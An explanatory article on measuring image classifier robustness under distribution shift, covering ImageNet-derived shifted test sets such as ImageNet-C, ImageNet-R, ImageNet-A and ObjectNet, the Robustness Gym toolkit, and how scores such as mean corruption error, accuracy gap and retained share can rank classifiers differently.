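# Measuring the robustness of image classifiers under distribution shift: methods, scores and pitfalls

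## Testing image classifiers on data unlike their training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, or class, from a fixed list. It reads the picture as a grid of numbers (the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel), computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples. Developers run labelled pictures through the network and adjust its internal parameters, usually many millions of them, until its answers agree with the labels.

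The best-known collection of labelled images is ImageNet. Its makers gathered images from search engines and the photo site Flickr and paid crowd workers to label them, producing more than 14 million labelled images in over 20,000 categories. Most research uses a smaller selection made by the organisers of an annual contest. It has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training and 50,000 for validation, and "ImageNet" usually means this selection.

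Researchers keep the validation images out of training because a network can memorise its training images and so do well on them. These held-out images, which come from the same source as the training data, form the standard test set. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the labelled one. Older papers often report top-5 accuracy instead, which counts an answer as right if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The highest meaningful score on either measure is below 100%, because by one estimate over 6% of the validation labels are wrong.

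### What the standard score leaves open

A classifier's accuracy on held-out images predicts its accuracy on further images from the same source fairly precisely. For a classifier that scores 76% on 50,000 test images, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points. The score doesn't support the same prediction for images from other sources. If nearly every training photograph of a snowplow contains snow, for example, a network could learn to recognise either the machine or the snow. The standard test would hardly distinguish the two, because its snowplows stand in snow too, but a photograph of a snowplow parked in a depot in July would.

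Chance in training can determine which of the two a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) studies training procedures that leave such choices open, and uses an epidemic as one simple example. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5 days. Both pairs fit the early data perfectly, but under the same equations about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second.

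D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network design, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). The copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 points, but the researchers still report substantial ambiguity in how such models behave on other kinds of images.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports accuracy across 1,000 identically configured training runs of the smaller ResNet-18. The estimated standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the validation images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. With that spread, two runs will differ by half a point or more on the drawings about one time in six, so a half-point gain between single runs can be due to chance alone. According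 to the paper, it is unknown why the spread grows on shifted images.

The standard score can still be a useful guide to accuracy on other images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents many cases in which accuracy on shifted images closely follows standard accuracy, along with clear exceptions. But researchers could discover this pattern only by testing classifiers on shifted images as well as on the standard test.

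### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. A shifted test set contains labelled images from the same classes as the training data, but collected or altered differently, and shifted accuracy is a model's accuracy on that set. Researchers also call the standard test set "in-distribution" (ID) and the shifted one "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

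Write x for an image and y for its label. The joint probability of meeting a certain image with a certain label factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Theorists sort shifts by which factor changes and which stays put.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x), the mix of images, but not P(y | x), the correct label for any given image. (In statistics, a "covariate" is an input variable.) For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs might be given dim, low-contrast ones, in which a tabby cat should still be labelled a tabby cat. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts changes of background, changes of camera sensor and deliberate tampering with pixels as covariate shifts.

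**Label shift** changes P(y), how common each class is, but not P(x | y), what members of each class look like. For example, a classifier might be trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, then used where 95% of the animals are cats. The cats look like those in training, but a classifier that leans towards "dog" in doubtful cases will now be wrong more often.

**Concept shift** changes P(y | x) while the images stay the same, so the correct labels change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) connects it with classes that people define relative to a frame of reference. For example, a photograph of a 1990 saloon did not belong in the class "vintage car" in 1995 but arguably does now.

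Papers don't all use these terms in the same way. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses "semantic shift" for a change in P(y) and links it to the appearance of classes that were absent from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with a new class, although its formal definition matches the one above. A classifier with 1,000 fixed classes cannot correctly label an image from any other class, so for new classes researchers test whether a system can flag the image as unfamiliar. This is a different task from classification under shift, and "OOD" in a paper's title may refer to either.

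Most robustness tests for image classifiers measure performance under covariate shift. They change the images while keeping the classes and their meanings fixed. The original labels may no longer apply if the changes are too severe, since nobody can recognise a beagle in a photograph that is blurred enough.

The size of a covariate shift is also hard to measure. Researchers can create a label shift of known size by unbalancing the classes. But *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) points out that measuring a covariate shift would in theory require specifying the joint distribution of all the pixels in both datasets, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The terms "near" and "far" shift mostly reflect how difficult the shift is. In practice, researchers judge the severity of a shift largely by how much accuracy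 their models lose on it, and they use the same loss to judge the models.

### Robustness Gym and its four kinds of test

Robustness tests for models that work on text were also scattered. Each existing tool supported only some kinds of test, so anyone who wanted a broad evaluation had to combine several tools. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source toolkit that tries to bring these tests together. The table shows the four kinds of test it distinguishes, with the paper's text examples and, in the last column, an equivalent for images.

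| Kind of test | How it works | Example with film reviews | Equivalent for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Filter an existing dataset | Only reviews under 50 words | Only the test photographs taken at night |
| Transformation | Alter the examples by a fixed procedure | Replace words with synonyms | Blur every test photograph |
| Evaluation set | Use another dataset, or write one | New reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist | Drawings of the same classes |
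| Attack | Alter the examples so as to exploit a weakness of the model | Add "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review | Nudge the pixels in whatever direction makes this classifier err |

Each test produces a *slice*, a collection of examples on which to score the model. Users group slices into a *test bench* and give it a version number. The toolkit records where each slice came from and which operations produced it, so that others can rebuild the same test. The *robustness report* it generates from a test bench is a single chart with one row per slice.

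For a sample report in the conference version of the paper, Goel and colleagues tested BERT, a widely used language model, on deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 90.9% of the time on the standard test set, but only 65.8% of the time on the same kind of sentence pairs with simulated typing errors. The report also shows how often the model gave each answer. Typing errors made the model answer "contradiction" more often, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

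The 79.5% accuracy on one slice of the sample report may not indicate a weakness, because the slice has only 39 examples. Its standard error is over six points, so the drop from 90.9% could well be due to chance. Readers are often drawn to the lowest score in a report with many rows, and that score often comes from the smallest slice.

Goel and colleagues had evidence that people rarely published such results. On 22 September 2020 they collected the available model cards, which are descriptions of models, for all 3,301 models on Hugging Face's public hub. Of these models, 2,133 had cards, but only 922 had cards with any text, and just 197 (6% of all models) had cards with any evaluation information. The figure is six years old and describes a hub for language models in its early days, but it explains why the toolkit emphasizes automatically generated reports.

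They also tried the toolkit on a commercial product, in a three-hour video session with a member of the team behind Salesforce's Einstein sentiment system, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team worried most about bias, so the session started with nine words related to identity, and the model did no worse on texts containing them. Texts on certain topics were another matter, with performance down by as much as 18%. Typing errors and paraphrases cost 6% and an outside dataset 5%. In total the paper reports 172 slices, 12 of them with degraded performance. (Its introduction counts 172 slices of three kinds, whereas the detailed account has 172 subpopulations plus four transformations and the outside dataset.)

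This is more a demonstration than an independent trial, because Salesforce employed several of the researchers and one of them operated the toolkit throughout. The count of 12 is also hard to interpret without more information. A statistical test with the customary 5% error rate would flag eight or nine of the 172 slices by chance, even if the model did equally well on all of them. An 18% drop on a large slice would be much less likely to occur by chance. Still, the session found a weakness where the team had not been looking, which is the best argument for testing on many slices.

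### From text to images

Robustness Gym has been only partly extended to images. Its documentation describes a toolkit for language models, and the slice builders listed there filter text by length, by phrase or by the overlap of words between two sentences. The page for a later release, version 0.1.2, refers to machine learning models in general and describes loading "text, images, videos, time-series" with a companion library, Meerkat, but every worked example on that page still uses a dataset of written questions.

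Support for images was in the companion library, Meerkat, which has a data type for pictures and a loader for WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in real applications. When Eyuboglu, Desai and Goel introduced Meerkat, they gave the example of selecting all the images taken at night to see how a model's performance varies with the time of day, which is a subpopulation test. Users could load images and divide them into subsets, but had to supply their own blurs, noise and drawings. Vision researchers have since built their own toolkits, including *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers both adversarial attacks and distribution shifts.

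"Robustness Gym style" testing of an image classifier can therefore only mean testing one model on many slices of data and putting the results in one report. The rows would cover the standard test set, a few of its subpopulations, altered copies of its images, and separately gathered sets. Adding a subpopulation takes almost no work because the predictions already exist and only need to be regrouped, whereas each altered copy needs a new run of the model, and a new set needs people to find and label pictures.

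Attacks fit the format less well because an attacker usually tailors the changes to one classifier. Two models in neighbouring columns may therefore have been tested on different images, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The other rows use the same images for every model, so readers can compare models on them. Vision researchers often run many models on the same slices, and one ImageNet testbed includes 204 models.

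A higher score on new data does not by itself show that a classifier is more robust. Suppose one classifier scores 76% on the standard test and 64% on newly gathered photographs, while another scores 80% and 68%. The second scores higher on both, but each loses 12 points on the new photographs. The second may cope better with unfamiliar pictures, or it may be better on all pictures and cope with a change of source no better than the first. It may also have trained on photographs much like the new ones, in which case they were hardly unfamiliar. The reported scores would be the same in all of these cases.

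## The shifted test sets and how each was built

Shifted test sets for ImageNet classifiers are either natural or synthetic. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if it contains existing images that were modified to test robustness. For example, photographs of foggy streets would be a natural shift, while ImageNet photographs with computer-generated fog added are a synthetic one.

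Researchers create synthetic shifts themselves, so they know what changed. For natural shifts, they have to work it out from where the images came from, and usually several things changed at once. The table lists the sets that papers report most often, plus some recent ones.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Source | Labels and filtering | Intended difference from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
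| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 versions | 1,000 | ImageNet validation images | Original labels | Image quality |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Google Images | Search term, then cleaning by hand | No colour, little texture |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Mostly Flickr | Crowd workers, then graduate students | Artistic style |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | iNaturalist, Flickr, DuckDuckGo | User labels, ResNet-50 filter, choice by hand | Difficulty |
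| ObjectNet | 50,000 (18,574 in shared classes) | 313 (113 shared) | Crowd workers' homes | Class set in advance, then a check by hand | Background, rotation, viewpoint |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 main frames with neighbours | 30 | ImageNet-Vid videos | Experts checked that frames look alike | Small changes over time |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 main frames with neighbours | 24 | YouTube-BB videos | As above | Small changes over time |
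| WILDS image tasks | Varies | Varies | Wildlife cameras, hospitals, satellites | Labels from each field | New place, hospital or year |
| CNS-Bench | 14 shifts at 5 severities | ImageNet classes | Image generator | Automatic filter | Weather or style, by degrees |
| ImageNet-ES | 1,000, in 54 conditions | 200 | Photographs of a screen | Original labels | Conditions of capture |
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 1,000, in 162 conditions | 200 | Photographs of prints | Original labels | Conditions of capture |

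### ImageNet-C: damaging the standard images

To make ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and chose 15 corruptions, or types of damage, in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
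- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of these corruptions imitate flaws found in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, for example, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object.

They then applied each corruption at five severities, which gives 75 versions of every validation image, or 3.75 million images. They randomized the corruptions where they could, so each photograph has its own fog cloud, for example. Every altered image keeps the label of the original, so no new labeling was needed.

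Finally, they saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files. An image with Gaussian noise therefore also has a little compression damage, and anyone who regenerates the noise but skips this step is running a slightly different test.

The benchmark lets researchers train on ImageNet and any other data, but they should not train on the 15 corruptions, and they should state clearly if they did. They may train on other distortions, including uniform noise, which looks a lot like Gaussian noise.

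Since the content and the labels stay the same, ImageNet-C isolates its intended difference better than the natural sets do. The severity levels are less clean. Fog at level 3 and brightness at level 3 have little in common except the number, because fog often hides the object and extra brightness seldom does. (The usual summary score, mean corruption error, tries to correct for this.)

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested whether artificial blur is a good proxy for real blur. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry", collected 1,000 photographs in 100 classes, and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these photographs. This supports the use of artificial damage for one of the four groups. Models trained on web images may also have seen such damage already, so the later LAION-C uses less familiar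 distortions.

### Sketches and other renditions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to test whether classifiers can recognise objects without colour and texture. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, accepted only black-and-white results, and started with 100 images per class. They then manually deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes.

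The sketch test set was designed to have 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, to match the validation set. Some classes had fewer than 50 after cleaning, so flipped and rotated copies made up the difference. Each copy counts as a separate image in the score but adds little information, so the set is effectively smaller than 50,000. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, classified 12% of the sketches correctly, compared with 56.5% of the standard test images.

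ImageNet-R ("R" for renditions) covers many more styles. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately collected renditions of ImageNet objects instead, such as cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys, mainly by searching Flickr. Crowd workers picked out the correct renditions, and graduate students then removed images with wrong or multiple labels.

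ImageNet-R also includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored copies, some pitch-black images and a "pirate ship" class that was collected incorrectly. Because the two sets share images, a model's improvements on both are not independent results.

ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, partly because some objects, such as radiators, rarely appear in art, and partly because annotators would struggle to tell similar classes apart in a cartoon, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. This makes the task easier in one respect, since a classifier has fewer similar classes to confuse. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on the full standard test, 92.1% on ordinary ImageNet images of these 200 classes, and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. The loss is therefore 56 points, but comparing the ImageNet-R score with the full standard test would give only about 40. Taori and colleagues avoid this mistake by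 cutting the standard test set down to the same classes whenever a shifted set covers only some of them.

Even with the classes matched, the 56 points include the effects of source as well as style. A plush strawberry differs from a real one in texture, but its photo probably also has a different background and was taken by a different sort of person for a different reason.

The same group also built StreetView StoreFronts, in which a classifier must recognise 20 types of business from pictures of their shop fronts. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the country (to France), only the year, or only the camera. The error rate roughly doubled in France, whereas changing the camera or year made relatively little difference. If the group had changed all three at once, they would have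 seen a similar increase in errors without knowing that the country caused most of it.

### ImageNet-A: keeping what a ResNet-50 gets wrong

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) built ImageNet-A by selecting photographs that a classifier failed on. The numbers below are for the dragonfly class.

1. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be embarrassing, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They left out rare classes, classes that overlap, and classes that have changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod".
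2. They downloaded images for these classes, relying on the labels and tags that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had supplied. This gave them 81,413 dragonfly images.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of every image. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they threw the image out. 8,925 images remained.
4. They allowed each kind of confusion at most 15 times, so that common mix-ups wouldn't dominate. 1,452 images remained.
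5. They picked clear images of a single class by hand and ended up with 80 dragonflies.

Only about one in a thousand of the downloaded dragonfly photographs was kept for the test set. Accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore measures performance on some of the hardest photographs the group could find, and does not estimate how often a classifier recognises a dragonfly on iNaturalist.

Step 5 matters because step 3 also selects for wrong labels. A network that correctly identifies a damselfly in a picture labelled "dragonfly" is counted as wrong, so the picture stays in the set. If 1% of the 81,413 downloads were mislabelled, nearly all of those 814 images would survive the filter and make up about 9% of the remaining images.

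The filter also ties the set to one model. The two ResNet-50s score close to zero by construction, so their scores don't show that they are unusually fragile. Their mistakes carry over to other networks. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the filtering, gets only about 2% right, while ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard images of these classes. This is good evidence that the networks of 2019 shared weaknesses.

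Because ImageNet-A keeps only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, it is harder to compare two models on it. If two classifiers fail on the same number of downloaded images, but one fails on the same images as ResNet-50 and the other on different ones, the second will score far higher on ImageNet-A. The filter also causes a sharp bend in a plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against standard accuracy, near ResNet-50's standard accuracy.

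### ObjectNet, and what Borji found in it

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to take new photographs for *ObjectNet*, because the photographs people upload to share tend to show objects from the usual side and in the usual place. Each worker received the name of a household object, without an example picture, and an animated box on their phone showed how to turn the object. The researchers chose at random among four kinds of room, three viewpoints and 50 rotations.

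5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, of which the researchers kept 50,000. Many workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of one on a screen. The researchers removed these photos, which made up 23% of the submissions, because models recognise them very easily.

The dataset shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Six ImageNet classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on its images of those classes than on ImageNet images of the same classes.

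The researchers attribute much of this loss to the unusual rooms, rotations and viewpoints. For one network, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst condition was 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. But the researchers ranked the conditions separately within each class before averaging, which inflates the differences. Each room has only about 40 photographs per class, so chance alone would put the best room more than ten points ahead of the worst. The overall drop doesn't depend on this ranking, but the explanation for it is less certain than the paper suggests. Phone cameras and indoor lighting also changed, and may account for some of the drop.

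Borji (2020) proposed another explanation in *ObjectNet Dataset*. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while ObjectNet photographs often show it among other things. If a photograph labelled "mouse" also shows a keyboard, a prediction of "keyboard" would count as wrong. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, then ran six networks on the contents of the boxes.

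Accuracy on the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than in the full-image results that Barbu and colleagues had published. When Borji ran the full images and the boxes through his own code, which is the fairer comparison, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

But Borji estimated that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, ObjectNet scores would still be at least 15 points below ImageNet scores. In a fuller analysis a year later, *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) still concluded that the networks do very badly on ObjectNet. Scores on the crops may also overstate how well the networks do compared with ImageNet, because a person had to point out the object first and nobody did this for the ImageNet photographs.

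Borji also looked at the labels and found a few that were plainly wrong, on images labelled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Other objects, including a tennis racket and a shovel, were nearly impossible for a person to recognise, and some classes overlap, such as T-shirt, sweater and dress. Borji gave examples rather than a count, so we can't work out how many points of the drop are due to bad labels. Barbu and colleagues also included some of the hard images on purpose. They told their checkers to be permissive, because a strict check would have favoured images that people find easy.

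### Video frames and field data

A classifier may recognise a dog in one frame of a video and miss it in the next, although a person would barely notice the difference. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, to measure this. They took frames from existing video datasets, and human experts checked which neighbouring frames really looked alike. The sets contain 57,897 images in 3,139 groups. (The counts of main frames that Taori and colleagues give, 1,109 and 2,530, add up to 500 more than that.)

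Researchers can score these sets in two ways. The first uses only the main frame of each group, which tests whether a classifier copes with images from video. The second also uses up to ten frames on either side and counts the classifier as right only if it gets every frame right. The median classifier scored 16 points lower the second way than the first on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 10 points lower on YTBB-Robust.

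The stricter score depends heavily on the number of frames. If a classifier were right on 95% of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all 21 frames right only 34% of the time. Real errors cluster in the same videos, so the actual drop is much smaller, but a wider window can lower the score but never raise it. As with attacks, the images that determine the score differ between models.

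The video sets use broad categories, 30 in one and 24 in the other, each covering several ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues suspect that YTBB-Robust's categories match ImageNet's classes poorly, and that this is why scores on it follow standard accuracy less closely.

The WILDS tasks differ more from ImageNet, and each comes with its own training data. One task is to identify animals in pictures from wildlife cameras at new locations. Another is to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that contributed no training images, and a third uses satellite images from later years than the training data. People who deploy classifiers face these shifts in practice. However, an ImageNet classifier has to be trained on each task before it can be tested, so the score depends on that training as well as on the original model.

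### How well people do

If people also did much worse on a shifted set, a classifier's drop in accuracy would be weaker evidence that the classifier lacks robustness. Taori and colleagues restrict their natural shifts to sets that people have carefully reviewed, and therefore argue that an ideal classifier should have no substantial accuracy gap between the original and shifted sets.

The best evidence that the images in ImageNet-V2 are not harder for everyone comes from a 2020 study of human accuracy by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues. Researchers had built ImageNet-V2 by repeating ImageNet's procedure to gather new photographs. People did about equally well on the original ImageNet test and on ImageNet-V2, while the best networks had lost about 11 percentage points on ImageNet-V2.

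The same researchers proposed a fairer way to score photographs that contain several objects. Under multi-label accuracy, annotators list every correct label for an image, and a classifier is right if it names any of them. This would solve the problem with the mouse and the keyboard, but as Borji notes, nobody had made such a list for ObjectNet. Multi-label accuracy can also reward a model that gives a correct label for the wrong part of the picture.

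The evidence is weaker for the other sets. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A. The students had memorised the class list to build the set, so this estimate may be too high for people in general. On ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues report about 95% for seven annotators, from a preliminary test in which people named the objects in a scene. Naming objects this way is easier than choosing the one label that the dataset uses.

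These rough ceilings matter far more for a network that scores 88% on ImageNet-A than for one that scores 2%, because at 88% many of the remaining errors could be on images that people also get wrong.

### Grading a shift, and photographing it again

In most natural test sets, a shift is either present or absent. For example, an image is either a sketch or a photograph. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) aims for natural-looking shifts that increase gradually, as ImageNet-C's corruptions do. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate its images.

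They first teach the generator new "words" that capture what each class looks like in ImageNet. Then, for each class and each shift (snow, for example), they train a small set of adjustments to the generator's parameters. If θ stands for the original parameters and Δ for the adjustments, the generator runs with

θ + s · Δ

where s sets the strength. At s = 0 the picture shows no added snow, and as s rises the snow gets heavier. The adjustments stay off during the early steps of generation, which fix the layout, so the object stays in roughly the same place. The published set has 14 shifts of weather and style.

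This lets researchers record a *failure point*, the smallest s at which a classifier gets a given image wrong. Two classifiers with the same average accuracy can have very different failure points, with one failing in light snow and the other only once snow covers the object. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and report that the ranking can change with the type and strength of the shift.

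However, the generator can make mistakes, and if s is too high, the picture may no longer show the right class. The researchers therefore built an automatic filter, which removed 88% of such images in a hand-labelled sample but also 12% of the good ones. The filter relies on two existing networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and may favour classifiers built on them, since it discards images that those networks score as unlike the class. The unshifted pictures also differ slightly from ImageNet's. A ResNet-50 classified 74% of them correctly before snow was added, so only the drop below 74% is due to the shift.

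Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES (2024) with a real camera instead, photographing ImageNet images shown on a screen under controlled conditions. Their 2025 follow-up, Diverse, uses prints. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* that the two sets draw on 1,000 original images, five from each of 200 classes, with 54 screen conditions and 162 print conditions.

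Rephotographing images from a screen or a sheet of paper changes the conditions of capture but keeps the content the same, so researchers can compare a classifier's results on each image. Suppose a classifier newly fails on 8% of the images and newly gets 3% right. Its accuracy falls by only 5 points, but its results have changed on 11% of the images, which separate test sets would not show. The screen or paper adds its own texture and colours, however, so rephotographing an image isn't quite the same as photographing the original subject.

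Wei and colleagues used the pairing to test whether synthetic corruptions can predict failures in front of a real camera. For each of 44 classifiers, they took images that it had classified correctly and ranked them by the probability it still gave the right class under synthetic corruption. The 20% of images with the lowest probability contained, on average, 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean image found 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruption therefore predicted failures better than clean-image confidence did, but it still missed a third of the failures on screens and more than half of those on prints.

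## Scores for the accuracy lost under a shift

Researchers usually condense a classifier's results on a standard and a shifted test set into a single score. There are several such scores, and which of two classifiers counts as more robust can depend on the score used.

### Shifted accuracy, gap and retained share

Write S for a classifier's standard accuracy and T for its shifted accuracy. The simplest score is T on its own. Two others compare T with S:

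accuracy gap = S − T

retained share = T / S

A classifier that drops from 76% to 40% has a gap of 36 percentage points and a retained share of 40/76, or about 53%.

Papers use other names for these scores. *RobustFormer* (2024), which tests classifiers on noisy videos, reports an "absolute robustness" of 1 − (S − T)/100 and a "relative robustness" of 1 − (S − T)/S. The absolute score restates the gap so that higher is better, and the relative score simplifies to T/S, the retained share. Taori and colleagues use "relative robustness" for something else, the gain in accuracy under shift from a change to a model, so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

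### Mean corruption error and relative mCE

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each of 15 corruptions at each of five severities. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so to combine the rates, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each classifier's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same images.

Let e(c, s) be the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and let r(c, s) be AlexNet's. The corruption error for c is

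CE(c) = [e(c, 1) + … + e(c, 5)] / [r(c, 1) + … + r(c, 5)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE(c). Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 1 by definition. Papers usually multiply by 100, so ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its errors are, on average over the corruptions, about 77% of AlexNet's.

The formula adds up the errors across severities before dividing by AlexNet's total, so a percentage point of error counts the same at severity 1 as at severity 5. Dividing at each severity first would give the mild severities more weight, because AlexNet makes fewer errors there.

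Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline can replace AlexNet, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error rate.

They also wanted to distinguish a classifier that holds up well under corruption from one that starts with few errors and then makes many more. For this they defined the relative mCE, which subtracts the errors on clean images. If e₀ and r₀ are the clean error rates of the classifier and of AlexNet, then

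relative CE(c) = [(e(c, 1) − e₀) + … + (e(c, 5) − e₀)] / [(r(c, 1) − r₀) + … + (r(c, 5) − r₀)]

and the relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions. It is the accuracy gap on each corruption, divided by AlexNet's gap. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) treats the mCE and the relative version as the field's basic metrics.

The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so read literally, it subtracts the clean error only once from the sum of five errors. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and the published results support this version. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rate on each corruption, which is enough to recompute ResNet-50's relative mCE approximately. Subtracting the clean error at every severity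 gives about 105, which matches the published 105.0, while subtracting it once gives about 80.

### Two classifiers that trade places

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, which is close to its real error rates. Classifier A misclassifies 24% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones, and classifier B misclassifies 20% and 58%. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only one corruption, and the error rates on corrupted images are averages over its five severities.

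| Score | A | B | Better | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | 100 − 60 = 40% | 100 − 58 = 42% | B | How often is the classifier right on corrupted images? |
| Corruption error | 60/80 = 0.75 | 58/80 = 0.725 | B | How many errors does it make on them, compared with AlexNet? |
| Accuracy gap | 60 − 24 = 36 points | 58 − 20 = 38 points | A | How many points does the corruption cost it? |
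| Relative corruption error | 36/37 = 0.97 | 38/37 = 1.03 | A | How large is that cost, compared with AlexNet's 37 points? |
| Retained share | 40/76 = 52.6% | 42/80 = 52.5% | Nearly tied | How many right answers are there on corrupted images, per right answer on clean ones? |

B is the better choice for images like these because it makes fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images, and therefore on any mixture of the two. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that a classifier that degrades more gradually might be preferable even if its overall performance is lower. A could be preferable on images more heavily corrupted than those in the test, since B's lead shrinks from four points on clean images to two on corrupted ones. Finding out whether A would overtake B would require a test at higher severities.

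The gap is more useful to someone who knows only the standard accuracy and wants to know how far it overstates accuracy on corrupted images. It can also help researchers judge whether a new design copes better with corruption or is simply better at recognising objects. It isn't a neutral measure for this purpose, because B had more accuracy to lose. (Effective robustness deals with this by comparing a model's shifted accuracy with the value that its standard accuracy predicts.)

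A and B also nearly tie on retained share because it counts right answers rather than errors. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) proposes a score for corruptions too faint to see, which divides the increase in the error rate by the clean error rate. A's errors grow by 36/24, or 150%, and B's by 38/20, or 190%. The two measures differ most for very accurate classifiers. If a classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, it makes twice as many errors but keeps 98% of its accuracy.

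The same disagreement affects a well-known conclusion about real networks. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is far better than AlexNet's 100, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the improvement on corrupted images came mostly from higher overall accuracy, and that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks. That holds if robustness means losing fewer points of accuracy, but robustness improved a lot when measured by retained share, which is about 51% for ResNet-50 and about 37% for AlexNet, judging from their error rates on each corruption.

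DenseNet-121 is a clearer case because it has a better mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) than ResNet-50, despite making slightly more errors on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%). When a classifier is less accurate than another on clean images but more accurate on the same corrupted images, it must also have a smaller gap and a larger retained share, so the choice of score matters much less.

### Cases in which the scores mislead

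A classifier that answers "goldfish" for every picture is right 0.1% of the time on any version of a test set with 1,000 equally common classes. Its accuracy gap is zero, its retained share is 100%, and its relative mCE is zero, all of which are better than any real network's results. Its shifted accuracy and its mCE of about 129, which is close to the worst possible value, show how poor it is. Every weak classifier has a milder form of this problem, since one with a standard accuracy of 30% can't lose more than 30 points. A gap therefore means little unless the paper also reports one of the two accuracies.

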